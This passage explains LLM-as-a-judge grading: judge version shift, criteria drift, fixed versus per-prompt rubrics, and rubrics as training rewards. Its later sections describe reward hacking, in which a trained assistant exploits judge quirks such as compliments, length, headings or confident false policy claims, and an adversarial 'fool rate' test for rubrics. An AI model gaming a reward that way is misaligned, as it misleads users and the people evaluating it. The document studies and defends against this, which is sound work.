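Replacing the judge usually changes more verdicts than rerunning it. When Yorke kept the default instructions but used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1, the overall score moved by 0.2 points, but 38.3% of outcomes changed. That was 19 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 was rerun three months later. Weighted kappa was 0.44 to 0.55 between different judges and 0.76 between runs of GPT-4.1.

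Grades can change even between versions of the same model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe how a new version may be uniformly stricter or more lenient, rank the proposals differently, or stop distinguishing between them.

| Model change | Average score | Change in the top 30% of proposals |
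|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | more lenient by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | no clear overall change, but stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | more lenient by 0.45, with 93% of proposals on one score | 59% |

Some of this turnover is noise, but it exceeded the turnover between reruns of the same version by 12, 35 and 14 percentage points respectively.

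Adding a constant to the scores can correct uniform leniency, but no formula based on the old score can restore an order that has changed. If two proposals had the same old score and now have different ones, the old score alone can't show which should be higher. Worse, the new Mistral judge gave almost every proposal the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal and could list the proposal's defects, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

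Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on a fixed set of examples before a new judge goes into use:

| Result on the fixed examples | What to do |
|---|---|
| More than half of the scores are identical, or good and flawed examples barely differ | keep the new judge out of use |
| The two versions' rankings agree less than reruns of either version do | rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
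| More than 10% of the examples cross the pass mark, with no other problem | adjust the scores |

They chose these thresholds after seeing part of their data, so the numbers are only a starting point. Small test sets can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the fixed examples, but 0.73 stricter on a larger set of proposals. Adjusting the scores on the larger set reduced disagreement about the pass mark from 33% to 19%, which is still a lot.

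The shop can build such a set from replies that people have already graded, including several with false promises. It should run the old judge on the set twice to learn how much the grades vary when the model stays the same.

### Criteria that change during grading

The human grades can shift as well, because people often discover what they want from a response while they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of a tool called EvalGen. EvalGen suggests criteria, has a person grade some outputs, and uses those grades to choose the automatic checks that best match the person's judgment. People in the study needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria, and some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen.

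Suppose one of the shop's graders reaches reply 60, which promises a customer her refund "very soon" when the policy allows 14 days. From then on, the grader takes off an accuracy point for vague promises about time. The first 59 replies may contain the same phrase with no penalty. If the shop compares the judge with these grades, it will blame the judge for an inconsistency that arose because the human grader changed the standard partway through.

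The grader has found a real gap in the definition, so it is better to plan for changes in the first round than to forbid them. The graders work through a development sample, record every case that the rubric doesn't settle, and agree on new wording. They then regrade the replies that the new wording could affect, here those that mention when a refund will arrive. Once the wording is stable, the shop locks it and runs the final test on a fresh sample. If a new problem appears in that sample, the graders note it but finish under the existing rules. The shop can then revise the criterion and test it again on other replies.

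Every stored grade should have a version number that identifies the definitions and anchors, the full judge prompt, the judge model and the rule for combining scores. A change to any of these creates a new version, and the shop shouldn't put grades from two versions on the same chart unless it has scored the same set of replies under both. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy in March could mean either that the assistant got worse or that the definition got stricter.

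After changing one criterion, the shop should also rescore a sample on the others, because new text in the prompt can affect any of the scores. The judge can usually rescore the whole archive inexpensively, but human regrading is expensive, so the shop can limit it to replies near the boundary that moved.

Graders' standards can also drift when the wording of the criteria stays the same, perhaps becoming stricter as the graders tire or more lenient after a run of bad replies. Giving each person the replies in a different random order keeps the drift from affecting the same replies every time. To measure it, the shop can mix 20 of the earliest replies back in near the end and count how many grades change.

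## Choosing between one fixed set and criteria written for each prompt

So far the shop has graded every reply on the same four criteria, but it could instead have a model write new criteria for each question. For the headphones question, the criteria would require a reply to state that the customer can no longer return them, mention the free repair and explain how to start one. A judge can check these points more easily than it can decide whether a reply is "helpful", but the shop has to trust a different list for every question.

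| | Fixed set | Per-prompt rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability across prompts | A clarity score refers to the same quality on every prompt. | A score of 70% can mean something different on every prompt. |
| Coverage of what this prompt needs | The judge has to work out for itself what the prompt needs. | The rubric names the facts and steps the prompt needs, but nothing its author failed to foresee. |
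| Cost | The designer writes one set, and every judge call uses the same text. | Every prompt needs its own list, often a longer one. |
| Ease of audit | A person can read the whole set in minutes. | Each criterion is easy to check, but there are too many to read. |
| Who can make mistakes | The author of the set can, and a mistake affects every prompt. | The generator can, and its mistakes vary between prompts unless it has a blind spot. |

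With criteria written for each prompt, as with weights that change from prompt to prompt, the designer can still rank systems fairly if every system answers the same prompts and is graded with the same rubrics. But if a model averages 80% on refund prompts and 60% on repair prompts, the gap may only mean that the repair rubrics are harder.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many calls the judge makes. *Rubrics as Rewards* used 16 responses to each training prompt, and its rubrics average 7.5 criteria. Judging each criterion separately takes an average of 120 calls per prompt, compared with 64 for four fixed criteria and 16 if the judge reads the whole list at once. Shan and Shao (2026) add in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model can store its processing of a fixed set and reuse it in every call, which it can't do with a rubric written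 on the spot. Writing each rubric in advance and using it for all 16 responses should allow some of that reuse.

### One medical question, graded both ways

Here is a per-prompt rubric for a question about warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The numbers are weights, and a response's grade is the weight it earns divided by the total weight, 3.7.

```
Question: I take warfarin and I've had a headache since
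this morning. Can I take ibuprofen?

1.0  advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees
1.0  tells the user to get emergency help if the headache is
     sudden and severe or follows a blow to the head
0.7  explains that ibuprofen and warfarin together can
     cause serious bleeding
0.7  names paracetamol as the usual alternative
0.3  mentions that taking paracetamol for several days can
     strengthen the effect of warfarin
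```

Suppose one response reads, "Avoid ibuprofen, because with warfarin it can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is the usual choice for a headache." A longer response makes all five points and then adds, "Skip your warfarin until the headache has gone."

| Response | Per-prompt rubric | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Relevance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with no emergency warning | 65% | 3 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
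| Complete, but tells the user to skip warfarin | 100% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The emergency warning matters because a sudden, severe headache in someone on warfarin can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. With the general criteria, a judge lowers the short response's helpfulness score only if it recognizes this danger without the reminder that the per-prompt rubric provides.

The longer response has the opposite problem. Skipping warfarin can lead to a dangerous clot, but the rubric has no criterion against it, so the response gets full marks. The author could add one, but nobody can list every false statement a response might contain. A general accuracy criterion covers the ones nobody predicted, as long as the judge recognises them as false.

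### What specific criteria add

Criteria written for each prompt make most sense when a good answer depends on particular facts. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Arora and colleagues published in 2025, has 5,000 prompts and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or nearly ten per prompt. The criteria contain the medical knowledge, so the GPT-4 models that judge the responses have less to work out.

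Few developers can pay clinicians to write criteria for every training prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* had o3-mini and GPT-4o write them instead. The generator saw a question and a reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The judge then scored responses in one of two ways. With explicit aggregation, it decided whether the response met each criterion, and a program calculated

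$$r(p,x) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j(p,x)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if response $x$ meets criterion $j$ for prompt $p$ and 0 otherwise. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls. With implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole weighted list and gave one overall score from 1 to 10.

For comparison, one run used correctness, completeness, concision and practical helpfulness as fixed criteria for every prompt, all weighted equally. In other runs, the judge gave an overall score using no criteria, either with or without the reference answer.

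The researchers used each kind of score to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They trained it separately on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. They tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench prompts and the science models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. These scores come from an earlier version of the paper:

| Score used in training | HealthBench prompts | GPQA Diamond |
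|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no criteria | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Overall score, with the reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Four fixed criteria, explicit aggregation | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Per-prompt rubric, explicit aggregation | 25.6–29.8% | 30.3–33.3% |
| Per-prompt rubric, implicit aggregation | 31.1–31.9% | 36.6–38.6% |

The ranges cover the two rubric generators. The often-quoted improvement of 28% is the relative difference between 24.9% and 31.9%.

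The four fixed criteria did no better than no criteria. With the same explicit aggregation, per-prompt rubrics scored between 0.9 and 5.1 points higher than the fixed set on the medical test. Implicit aggregation added another 5.5 points with o3-mini's rubrics and 2.2 with GPT-4o's, so how the scores were combined mattered about as much as switching from fixed to per-prompt criteria. On the science test, the fixed set did slightly better than per-prompt rubrics with explicit aggregation, but the scores varied too much between runs to show which was better.

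The researchers conclude that a judge can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can. But they used simple default weights, and better ones might work as well as the judge. Letting the judge combine the criteria into one grade, called implicit aggregation, also has the usual drawback of a holistic grade, because nobody can tell which criteria lowered a response's score.

Another experiment trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with implicit aggregation. Fixed criteria led to a score of 29.0%, and per-prompt rubrics led to 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 35.6%. Removing the weights (37.6%) or the pitfalls (38.4%) made little difference. This is the paper's strongest evidence for specific criteria, and it suggests that a designer should spend more time on what the criteria cover than on whether to weight one at 0.7 or 0.8.

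Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer, which the generator saw but whoever wrote the fixed criteria didn't. A judge that gave an overall score with the reference answer in its prompt did nearly as well as the best rubrics (31.6% against 31.9%). When o3-mini wrote HealthBench rubrics without reference answers, the trained model's score fell from 35.9% to 32.4%, and other generators without references led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. These scores are still above the 29.0% for fixed criteria, but the comparison is rough because the experiments differ slightly.

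HealthBench may also favour this kind of training, since it too grades responses on lists of specific points. A model that has learned to cover such lists could score higher on HealthBench without giving better advice by other standards.

### Rubrics written from the prompt alone

Most everyday prompts have no reference answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs only the prompt. GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric before any responses exist, and a judge uses the same criteria to grade every response to that prompt. Each criterion earns 1 point if met, 0.5 if partly met and 0 if not met. Another model writes short programs to check exact requirements, such as a word limit or a required phrase.

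The judge also gives each response an overall score without seeing the rubric. If $s_r$ is the rubric score, $s_g$ the overall score and $s_c$ the share of program checks that the response passes, all between 0 and 1, the grade is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_g + s_c}{3}$$

or the average of $s_r$ and $s_g$ if there is nothing for a program to check. The table gives results on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge.

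| Scores used | Factuality | Precise instructions | Safety | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 76.8 | 61.8 | 90.5 | 80.0 |
| Per-prompt rubric | 69.4 | 54.4 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Both | 79.7 | 68.3 | 92.2 | 84.7 |
| Both, with program checks | 79.5 | 71.0 | 92.2 | 85.1 |

On its own, the per-prompt rubric did worse than an overall score with no written criteria, by more than seven points on factuality. A likely reason is that, as with the warfarin rubric, a list of what a response should contain doesn't cover every false claim the response might add.

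Combining the rubric score with the overall score worked much better than using either alone. Weng and colleagues argue that the rubric catches particular omissions while the overall score reflects how well the response works as a whole. Averaging two judgments also reduces noise, which may explain some of the gain. Program checks added less overall, but they helped where an exact rule applied.

The overall score had ranked finished responses better than the rubric, but the rubric worked better as a training reward. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 50.4 on WritingBench and reached 53.2 with the overall score as its reward, 57.9 with the rubric, 58.4 with both, and 59.3 with the program checks added. Perhaps specific criteria help most while a model still misses basic requirements. Designers should test a rubric in the way they plan to use it.

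### Mistakes in generated rubrics

Generated rubrics can be wrong, which is why RubricBench exists. Shan and Shao describe it as a set of 1,147 comparisons for testing how reliable rubric-guided grading is. An example in *Rubrics as Rewards* shows how a generated rubric can be wrong.

The question describes a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he needs in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a formula to calculate a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), then recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The generated rubric's two essential criteria are applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq. Its three important criteria cover the reason for the smaller dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. It also has one optional criterion and one pitfall.

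One response might recommend about 150 mEq and explain why a full correction is risky. Another might apply the formula correctly, cite the patient's data and recommend all 780 mEq. Each would meet one essential and one important criterion. With the paper's category weights, and leaving out the pitfall, both would get 1.7 out of 4.4, although the second recommends about five times the reference dose.

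This happens because the formula adds up points. The generator's instructions define an essential criterion as one that a response must meet to be valid, but under the formula a response that misses it loses only some of its points. If the recommended dose really is essential, it should be a gate, so that a response without it fails regardless of its other points.

The pitfall should separate the two responses, but its wording could favour the dangerous one. It begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", which describes the dangerous response. The printed example gives this criterion a weight of −1, so a match correctly lowers the score. The explicit runs, however, gave pitfalls a weight of +0.8, on the assumption that their wording describes good behaviour. Applying +0.8 to this wording would rank the 780 mEq response first. Before using a generated rubric,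 a designer should check that each criterion's wording matches the sign of its weight.

A rubric can also repeat a mistake in its source. If 150 mEq were the wrong dose, the judge would penalise every response that gave the right one, and those low scores would look justified.

Reading all 154,808 criteria in the medical collection isn't realistic, since it would take about 1,290 hours at 30 seconds each. The generator was told to write seven to 20 criteria per question and averaged 7.5, which suggests that it usually stopped near the minimum, so a reader should look for missing criteria as well as faulty ones.

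Automatic tests can catch some of these problems. The researchers had o3 make worse versions of medical answers that clinicians had approved, for example by removing a warning or adding an outdated claim. After people checked the results, 3,027 pairs of original and damaged answers remained. On these pairs, judges of every size tested did better with rubrics than without them. A designer could use similar pairs to test the rubrics themselves, and rewrite any rubric that scores the damaged answer as high as the good one.

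Another option is to generate several rubrics for a prompt and average the scores. Shan and Shao write this as

$$r(p,x) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P(R \mid p)}\left[r_R(p,x)\right]$$

where $r_R$ is the score under rubric $R$, and $P(R \mid p)$ is the range of rubrics that the generator might write for the prompt. If each rubric had an independent 20% chance of leaving out the emergency warning, three rubrics would all leave it out less than 1% of the time. The mistakes may not be independent, however. If the generator doesn't know about the danger, a hundred rubrics could all omit it. Shan and Shao present the idea as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

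A different rubric writer can help with blind spots, but it may introduce its own. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3.5-397B as the rubric writer, accuracy with the rubric alone fell from 77.0 to 75.0. Safety improved by 3.4 points, but the category with several equally good answers fell by 10.9. Including the overall score and program checks reduced the total drop to 0.6 points.

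### Where four fixed criteria are enough

Fixed criteria work best when the prompts resemble one another. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, used them to evaluate search systems. Researchers normally pay people to label how relevant each passage is to a query, from 0 to 3, and use the labels to score the systems. In this study, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored each passage on four criteria:

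| Criterion | What the judge scores |
|---|---|
| Exactness | how precisely the passage answers the query |
| Topicality | whether the passage is about the whole query, not just one word of it |
| Coverage | how much of the passage is about the query and related subjects |
| Contextual fit | whether the passage gives useful background |

A final call used the four scores to choose a relevance label. On the main collection, which had 25 queries and 4,414 passages to judge, ranking the search systems by these labels gave almost the same order as ranking them by human labels. The rank correlation was 0.99, the highest in a 2024 competition whose entries included much larger judge models.

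Agreement on individual passages was much lower. The judge gave the same label as people for 39% of passages and was one level off for another 38%. When it was off by two or more levels, it was too lenient 92% of the time. It gave a label of 2 or 3 to 41% of the passages that people labelled irrelevant.

Both results can be true because the leniency affected all the systems in much the same way, and a rank correlation only measures their order. Someone could use these labels to find the best search system, but using them to filter out irrelevant passages would leave many in.

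The correlation of 0.99 is also weak evidence that the task needs four criteria. Topicality alone did just as well on the main collection, and all of the 15 best entries in the competition reached at least 0.98. On two older collections, the best single criterion varied with the judge model, so using all four mainly avoided the risk of picking a bad one. Using all four required five calls, which took about 5.4 times as long as a single-prompt method with the same small model.

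Farzi and Dietz also make a direct comparison with RUBRIC, an existing method that creates a separate set of questions for each query and tests whether a passage answers them. Both methods used the same judge, FLAN-T5-large.

| Collection | Four fixed criteria | RUBRIC |
|---|---|---|
| LLMJudge (2023 data) | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | 0.965 | 0.974 |
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | 0.987 | 0.961 |

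The figures are rank correlations with the human ranking of systems. Farzi and Dietz treat differences of 0.005 as ties, so each method won once and they tied on the main collection. Writing new criteria for each query therefore brought no clear benefit for ranking search systems. The finding is narrow, because every prompt was a search query and every response a short passage. An assistant that answers medical questions, edits poems and writes code would be a much harder test for four fixed criteria.

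### General headings with concrete checks

A fixed set can include more detail without becoming specific to one prompt. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that produces five general criteria, each with several concrete checks. Under "Factual Accuracy & Context Consistency", for instance, the judge should verify names, numbers and dates, look for contradictions, and prefer an admission of uncertainty to a guess.

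The method starts from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. For each pair, a model writes criteria that might explain the choice, and a judge uses them to pick a winner. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. A program then collects the criteria and keeps those that differ most in meaning. The process stopped after 70 pairs because new criteria had begun to repeat old ones. A model then organised the remaining criteria, about 60 in total, under the five headings.

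Xie and colleagues applied one such set to four benchmarks without adapting it. These are the accuracies with Qwen3-32B as the judge:

| Criteria in the prompt | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 82.5% |
| Instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark | 83.2% | 82.9% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| Auto-Rubric, five headings with checks | 82.3% | 86.3% |

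The five headings gave the best average, but a well-written general prompt did slightly better on RewardBench 2. Putting the same criteria in a flat list instead of under headings lowered the RewardBench 2 score by about one point, to 81.1%.

The set helped with subjects it never mentions. Accuracy on another benchmark, RM-Bench, rose by 6.6 points for chat, 2.6 for maths and 2.1 for code. Xie and colleagues explain this with individual cases. In a programming task, the judge used the criterion about following requirements to identify that a function returned the wrong type of data. In a maths task, it used the accuracy criterion to flag rounding too early. In effect, the judge made the general criteria specific while grading. This avoids the need to write a rubric for each prompt, but it depends on the judge's ability, and nobody sees the specific criteria in advance. For some safety prompts,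 the set made no difference.

The choice of checks still matters, because a general heading doesn't help much if every check under it covers a situation that rarely occurs. When Roy and colleagues ran Auto-Rubric on UltraFeedback, few of the resulting criteria applied to a typical prompt.

Other systems write specific criteria before grading. QA-LIGN, which Shan and Shao include in their survey, breaks fixed principles into questions. OpenRS starts from general principles and adapts its criteria to each pair of responses. This lets the criteria focus on the differences between the two responses, but a response may then be graded on different criteria in different pairs, which makes its results harder to compare. Developers can also fine-tune a judge to write critiques or adapt to a rubric it receives. Xie and colleagues list DeepSeek-GRM among such models and note that this training is expensive.

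### A fixed core with a few specific criteria

The remaining option is to keep the criteria that mean the same thing for every prompt and add a few for each one. RLCF, another method in Shan and Shao, combines a checklist for each prompt, criteria that apply to all prompts, and programs that verify exact requirements.

For the shop, helpfulness is the natural criterion to make specific, because what a customer needs changes with every question. Accuracy, relevance and clarity can stay as they are. The headphones question needs three points: she can't return them, the shop will repair them free, and she can start the repair at a branch or online. Reply A makes none of these points, B makes one and C makes all three. If no points earn a 1 and all three earn a 5, the scores look like this:

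| Reply | Helpfulness (checklist) | Accuracy | Relevance | Clarity | Equal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| C | 5.0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.8 |

With the original definition of helpfulness, A had the highest equally weighted mean. It now has the lowest, and C comes first because it gives the customer everything she needs. However, the checklist counts A's false promise twice, under helpfulness and accuracy, because the first point on the list is also a fact from the policy. The shop can accept this if it uses accuracy as a gate, because A would fail anyway.

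The generator needs the returns policy in its prompt for the same reason that the medical generators needed reference answers. Without it, a model could easily write a checklist that assumes a 60-day returns window. The shop also doesn't need a new checklist for every message. If most questions concern late returns, faulty items, refunds and missing parcels, it is safer to use four checklists that an employee has read than thousands of unread ones.

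The shop should report the average checklist score separately from the scores on the fixed criteria. A drop in the clarity score from March to April suggests that the replies have become harder to read. A drop in the checklist score could also mean that customers asked harder questions or that the generator wrote longer lists. Running the old checklists on a sample of new replies would help separate these causes.

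### Which to use

The choice depends on what the grades are for and how much the prompts vary.

| Use of the grades | Similar prompts | Very different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | a fixed set | a fixed set with concrete checks, or per-prompt rubrics that all systems share |
| Tracking a product over time | a fixed set | a fixed core, with per-prompt criteria reported separately |
| Deciding whether a response can go out | fixed gates, with a checklist for each common type of question | fixed gates, with a per-prompt rubric based on a trusted source |
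| Finding out what a response lacks | a checklist for each common type of question | a per-prompt rubric |

It makes sense to start with a fixed set and look at the responses it grades wrongly. If the judge keeps missing facts that only some prompts require, criteria written for each prompt should help. If it detects the right faults but gives them too little weight, changing the scoring formula takes less work. Per-prompt rubrics are worth the effort only if the designer can give the generator a reliable source and have someone check a sample of what it writes. Without both, a fixed set is safer because its mistakes are in one place, where people can find them.

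## Using the criteria as a reward in training

Criteria that work well for grading finished replies can still fail as a training reward. Suppose a judge gives slightly too much credit to replies that open with a compliment, and one reply in a hundred opens that way. The error hardly changes the average score. But training an assistant on those scores may soon lead it to open most replies with a compliment.

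Most of the experiments below use a training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, often 16, and the judge scores them. In its usual form, the algorithm turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose 15 replies score 4.0 and the one with the compliment scores 4.2. Its advantage is 3.9, and it would also be 3.9 if the reply had scored 5.0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead. When nothing else separates the replies, a small quirk of the judge therefore has the same effect as a large difference in quality.

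Testing the judge before training gives only limited protection, because the test replies come from the model before training has changed it. If few of those replies contain compliments, the judge could agree well with people on the test and still misjudge replies that contain them.

A bad response can earn a high score because the judge misreads it or because it satisfies the criterion as written. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from work by Mahmoud and colleagues. A stronger judge helps with misreading, but only better criteria or a different formula can help when the criterion's wording is at fault.

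### A shortcut for each criterion

A model can easily raise its score on each of the four familiar criteria without writing a better reply. Headings and bullet points can raise the clarity score, even in a two-sentence reply. Length can raise the helpfulness score, since a longer reply is more likely to contain something the customer needs, and so can praise that makes the reply seem friendly. An official, confident tone can raise the accuracy score if the judge has nothing to check the claims against. Restating the question can raise the relevance score, because every word of the restatement is on topic.

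A reply that uses these substitutes might begin, "Great question! You want to know whether you can return headphones that arrived 40 days ago. Our official policy guarantees returns for 60 days, so you are fully covered." A judge that hasn't been given the policy could score this above the plain, correct reply.

The earlier definitions close some of these gaps. For example, relevance is how much of the reply serves the request, and a restatement does not serve it. However, a definition only helps if the judge applies it to replies unlike those it was tested on.

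### How often a criterion can be fooled

Roy and colleagues measure this weakness directly. For each criterion, one model writes responses that aim for a high score while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores them, and a third model, the verifier, decides whether each high-scoring response really violates the purpose. The verified fool rate of criterion $c$ is

$$\text{VFR}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[J(p_i, x_i; c) \geq \tau\right] V_i$$

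where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the judge's score reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_i$ is 1 if the verifier confirms the violation. Roy and colleagues used 500 responses per criterion and a threshold of 7 out of 10. If 300 of the 500 score at least 7 and the verifier confirms 232 violations, the rate is 46.4%.

The next table gives averages over their four collections of preference pairs. Alpha measures agreement among three judge models, and the fool rate uses one of them, DeepSeek-V3.

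| Criteria | Alpha | Verified fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% |
| AgentEval (the four familiar criteria) | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 0.558 | 51.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, repaired with a limit on lost agreement | 0.519 | 36.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired with no limit | 0.488 | 29.9% |

Agreement between judges on a criterion doesn't show how easily they can be fooled when applying it. On HH-RLHF, the Inverse Constitutional AI criteria had an alpha of 0.805 but a verified fool rate of 68.7%. Alpha measures agreement on scores for ordinary pairs of responses, so it can't show how a judge will score responses written to mislead the judge.

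A low rate can also be misleading. AgentEval's familiar, broadly worded criteria had a lower rate than the PReMISE set repaired with a limit on lost agreement. Roy and colleagues attribute this to precise criteria giving the attacking model a precise target, while broad ones allow so many kinds of response that a clear violation is hard to find. A criterion like "is helpful" may therefore look safe partly because nobody can show that a response violates it. Auto-Rubric's criteria have a low rate partly because they seldom apply to a prompt.

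Repairing the wording lowered the PReMISE rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.519. The repair procedure was supposed to accept only changes that didn't reduce agreement on its development data, so the small loss must have occurred on other data. The repaired sets have 18 criteria instead of 20, but this can't explain the whole improvement. Even if the two missing criteria had been fooled every time, removing them would only have lowered the average to 40.4%. Accuracy at predicting preferences hardly changed (65.0% before, 64.9% after), so these repairs made the criteria harder to fool but no better at ranking ordinary responses.

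The verifier makes mistakes too. Three people labelled 42 high-scoring responses, 25 from the attacking model and 17 ordinary ones. The verifier flagged 22 as violations, and a majority of the labellers agreed on 16, a precision of 72.7%. Because only 22 responses were flagged, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 52% to 87%. The verifier also missed three of the 19 responses that the majority considered violations. Most of the false alarms were correct responses with a suspicious style. Roy and colleagues call the fool rate a lower bound because a stronger attacker might find more weaknesses, but false alarms inflate it. The comparison of fool rates before and after repair is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

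### Repairing one criterion

Roy and colleagues let a model rewrite criteria using a fixed list of seven repairs, so that it can't quietly widen a criterion while fixing it. The model sees examples of good and bad responses that the judge scored correctly, as well as ones it scored wrongly. Here is how the main repairs could work on a criterion for the shop:

```
Before
Next steps: the reply is well organised and gives the customer
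helpful instructions. Score 1 to 5.
```

```
After
Next steps: how completely the reply tells the customer what to
do, assuming that its statements are true.
NA = the customer's question requires no action
5  = every step, including where to do it and any deadline
3  = the main step, but a later step or detail is missing
1  = no step the customer could take
Use 4 and 2 for replies in between.
Score at most 2 if the reply doesn't tell the customer enough to begin.
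Do not reward headings, numbered lists or repeated steps.
```

Rule for the final grade: if accuracy is below 3, the grade is
at most 2, whatever the reply scores on next steps.
```

The first repair splits the criterion because "well organised" belongs under clarity, and keeping it here would let a neat layout make up for missing instructions. The new wording also replaces "helpful instructions" with things a judge can find in the text. Roy and colleagues similarly replace "shows good reasoning ability" with a requirement to state assumptions and intermediate steps.

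The NA line is an applicability condition that depends on the customer's question, which the assistant can't change. If it depended on the reply instead, the assistant could learn to avoid giving instructions whenever doing so would remove a low score from its average.

The score cap keeps minor strengths from outweighing a serious fault. A reply might explain in detail how to pack the headphones but never mention where to take them. Without the cap, a judge could give it 3 or 4 for the detail.

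The do-not-reward line names surface features that have earned undeserved points. It's most useful for faults people have already seen, since the next shortcut may be one nobody listed. Adding a prohibition for every new trick would also make the criterion long and give the judge more to misapply, which is a good reason for Roy and colleagues' limit of two.

The last rule prevents a high score for next steps from offsetting false information. It works like the accuracy gate described earlier, except that it limits the grade instead of setting it to zero.

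Another repair adds a warning about a known type of false success. In a criterion about expertise, Roy and colleagues state that citing a paper's title without discussing its contents doesn't count as expertise. They did not train a model with any of their repaired criteria, so a lower fool rate is promising but doesn't establish that training would go better.

### Telling excellent responses from good ones

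A developer can't remove every mistake from a reward, so it helps to know which ones do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the most damaging mistakes are those made in scoring the best responses.

Their analysis covers training that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(x \mid p)$ is the starting model's probability of writing response $x$ to prompt $p$, the ideal result of this training is

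$$\pi(x \mid p) \propto \pi_0(x \mid p)\, e^{r(p,x)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the reward ranks the starting model's responses from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, with no ties. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the response that the reward places at rank $u$, on the same scale, the trained model's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

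The exponential gives high ranks far more influence than low ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the responses in the top tenth make up 63% of what the trained model writes, and those in the bottom half make up less than 1%. A reward that reverses the order of the worst 20% of responses would therefore do almost no harm, but one that reverses the best 20% would lead the model to write responses at the 80th percentile as the penalty weakens.

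Zhang and colleagues used this result to improve per-prompt rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a first version of each rubric from the prompt alone. A program then scored several candidate responses, picked the top two, and had GPT-4.1 add or revise criteria to capture the difference between them. In a medical example, two strong responses tied until a new criterion required mentioning urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

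Each version of the rubrics was used to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The accuracy columns show how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's preference between two strong responses or between two weaker ones.

| How the rubrics were written | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs | Win rate, medical | Win rate, finance |
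|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Revised with one pair of good responses | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Revised with one pair of excellent responses | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Revised with four excellent pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Revised with four excellent pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Accuracy on pairs of strong responses is below 50% because ties count as errors. Even the best rubrics often gave two strong responses the same score or scored the worse one higher. Revising the rubrics still improved the results of training. In the medical runs, a model trained to imitate strong responses won 25.8% of comparisons. Training on the first version of the rubrics did worse than that, and training on the best revised version did clearly better.

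When Zhang and colleagues extended the training, models trained on the first version of the rubrics, or on one revised with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Models trained on repeatedly revised rubrics declined much later.

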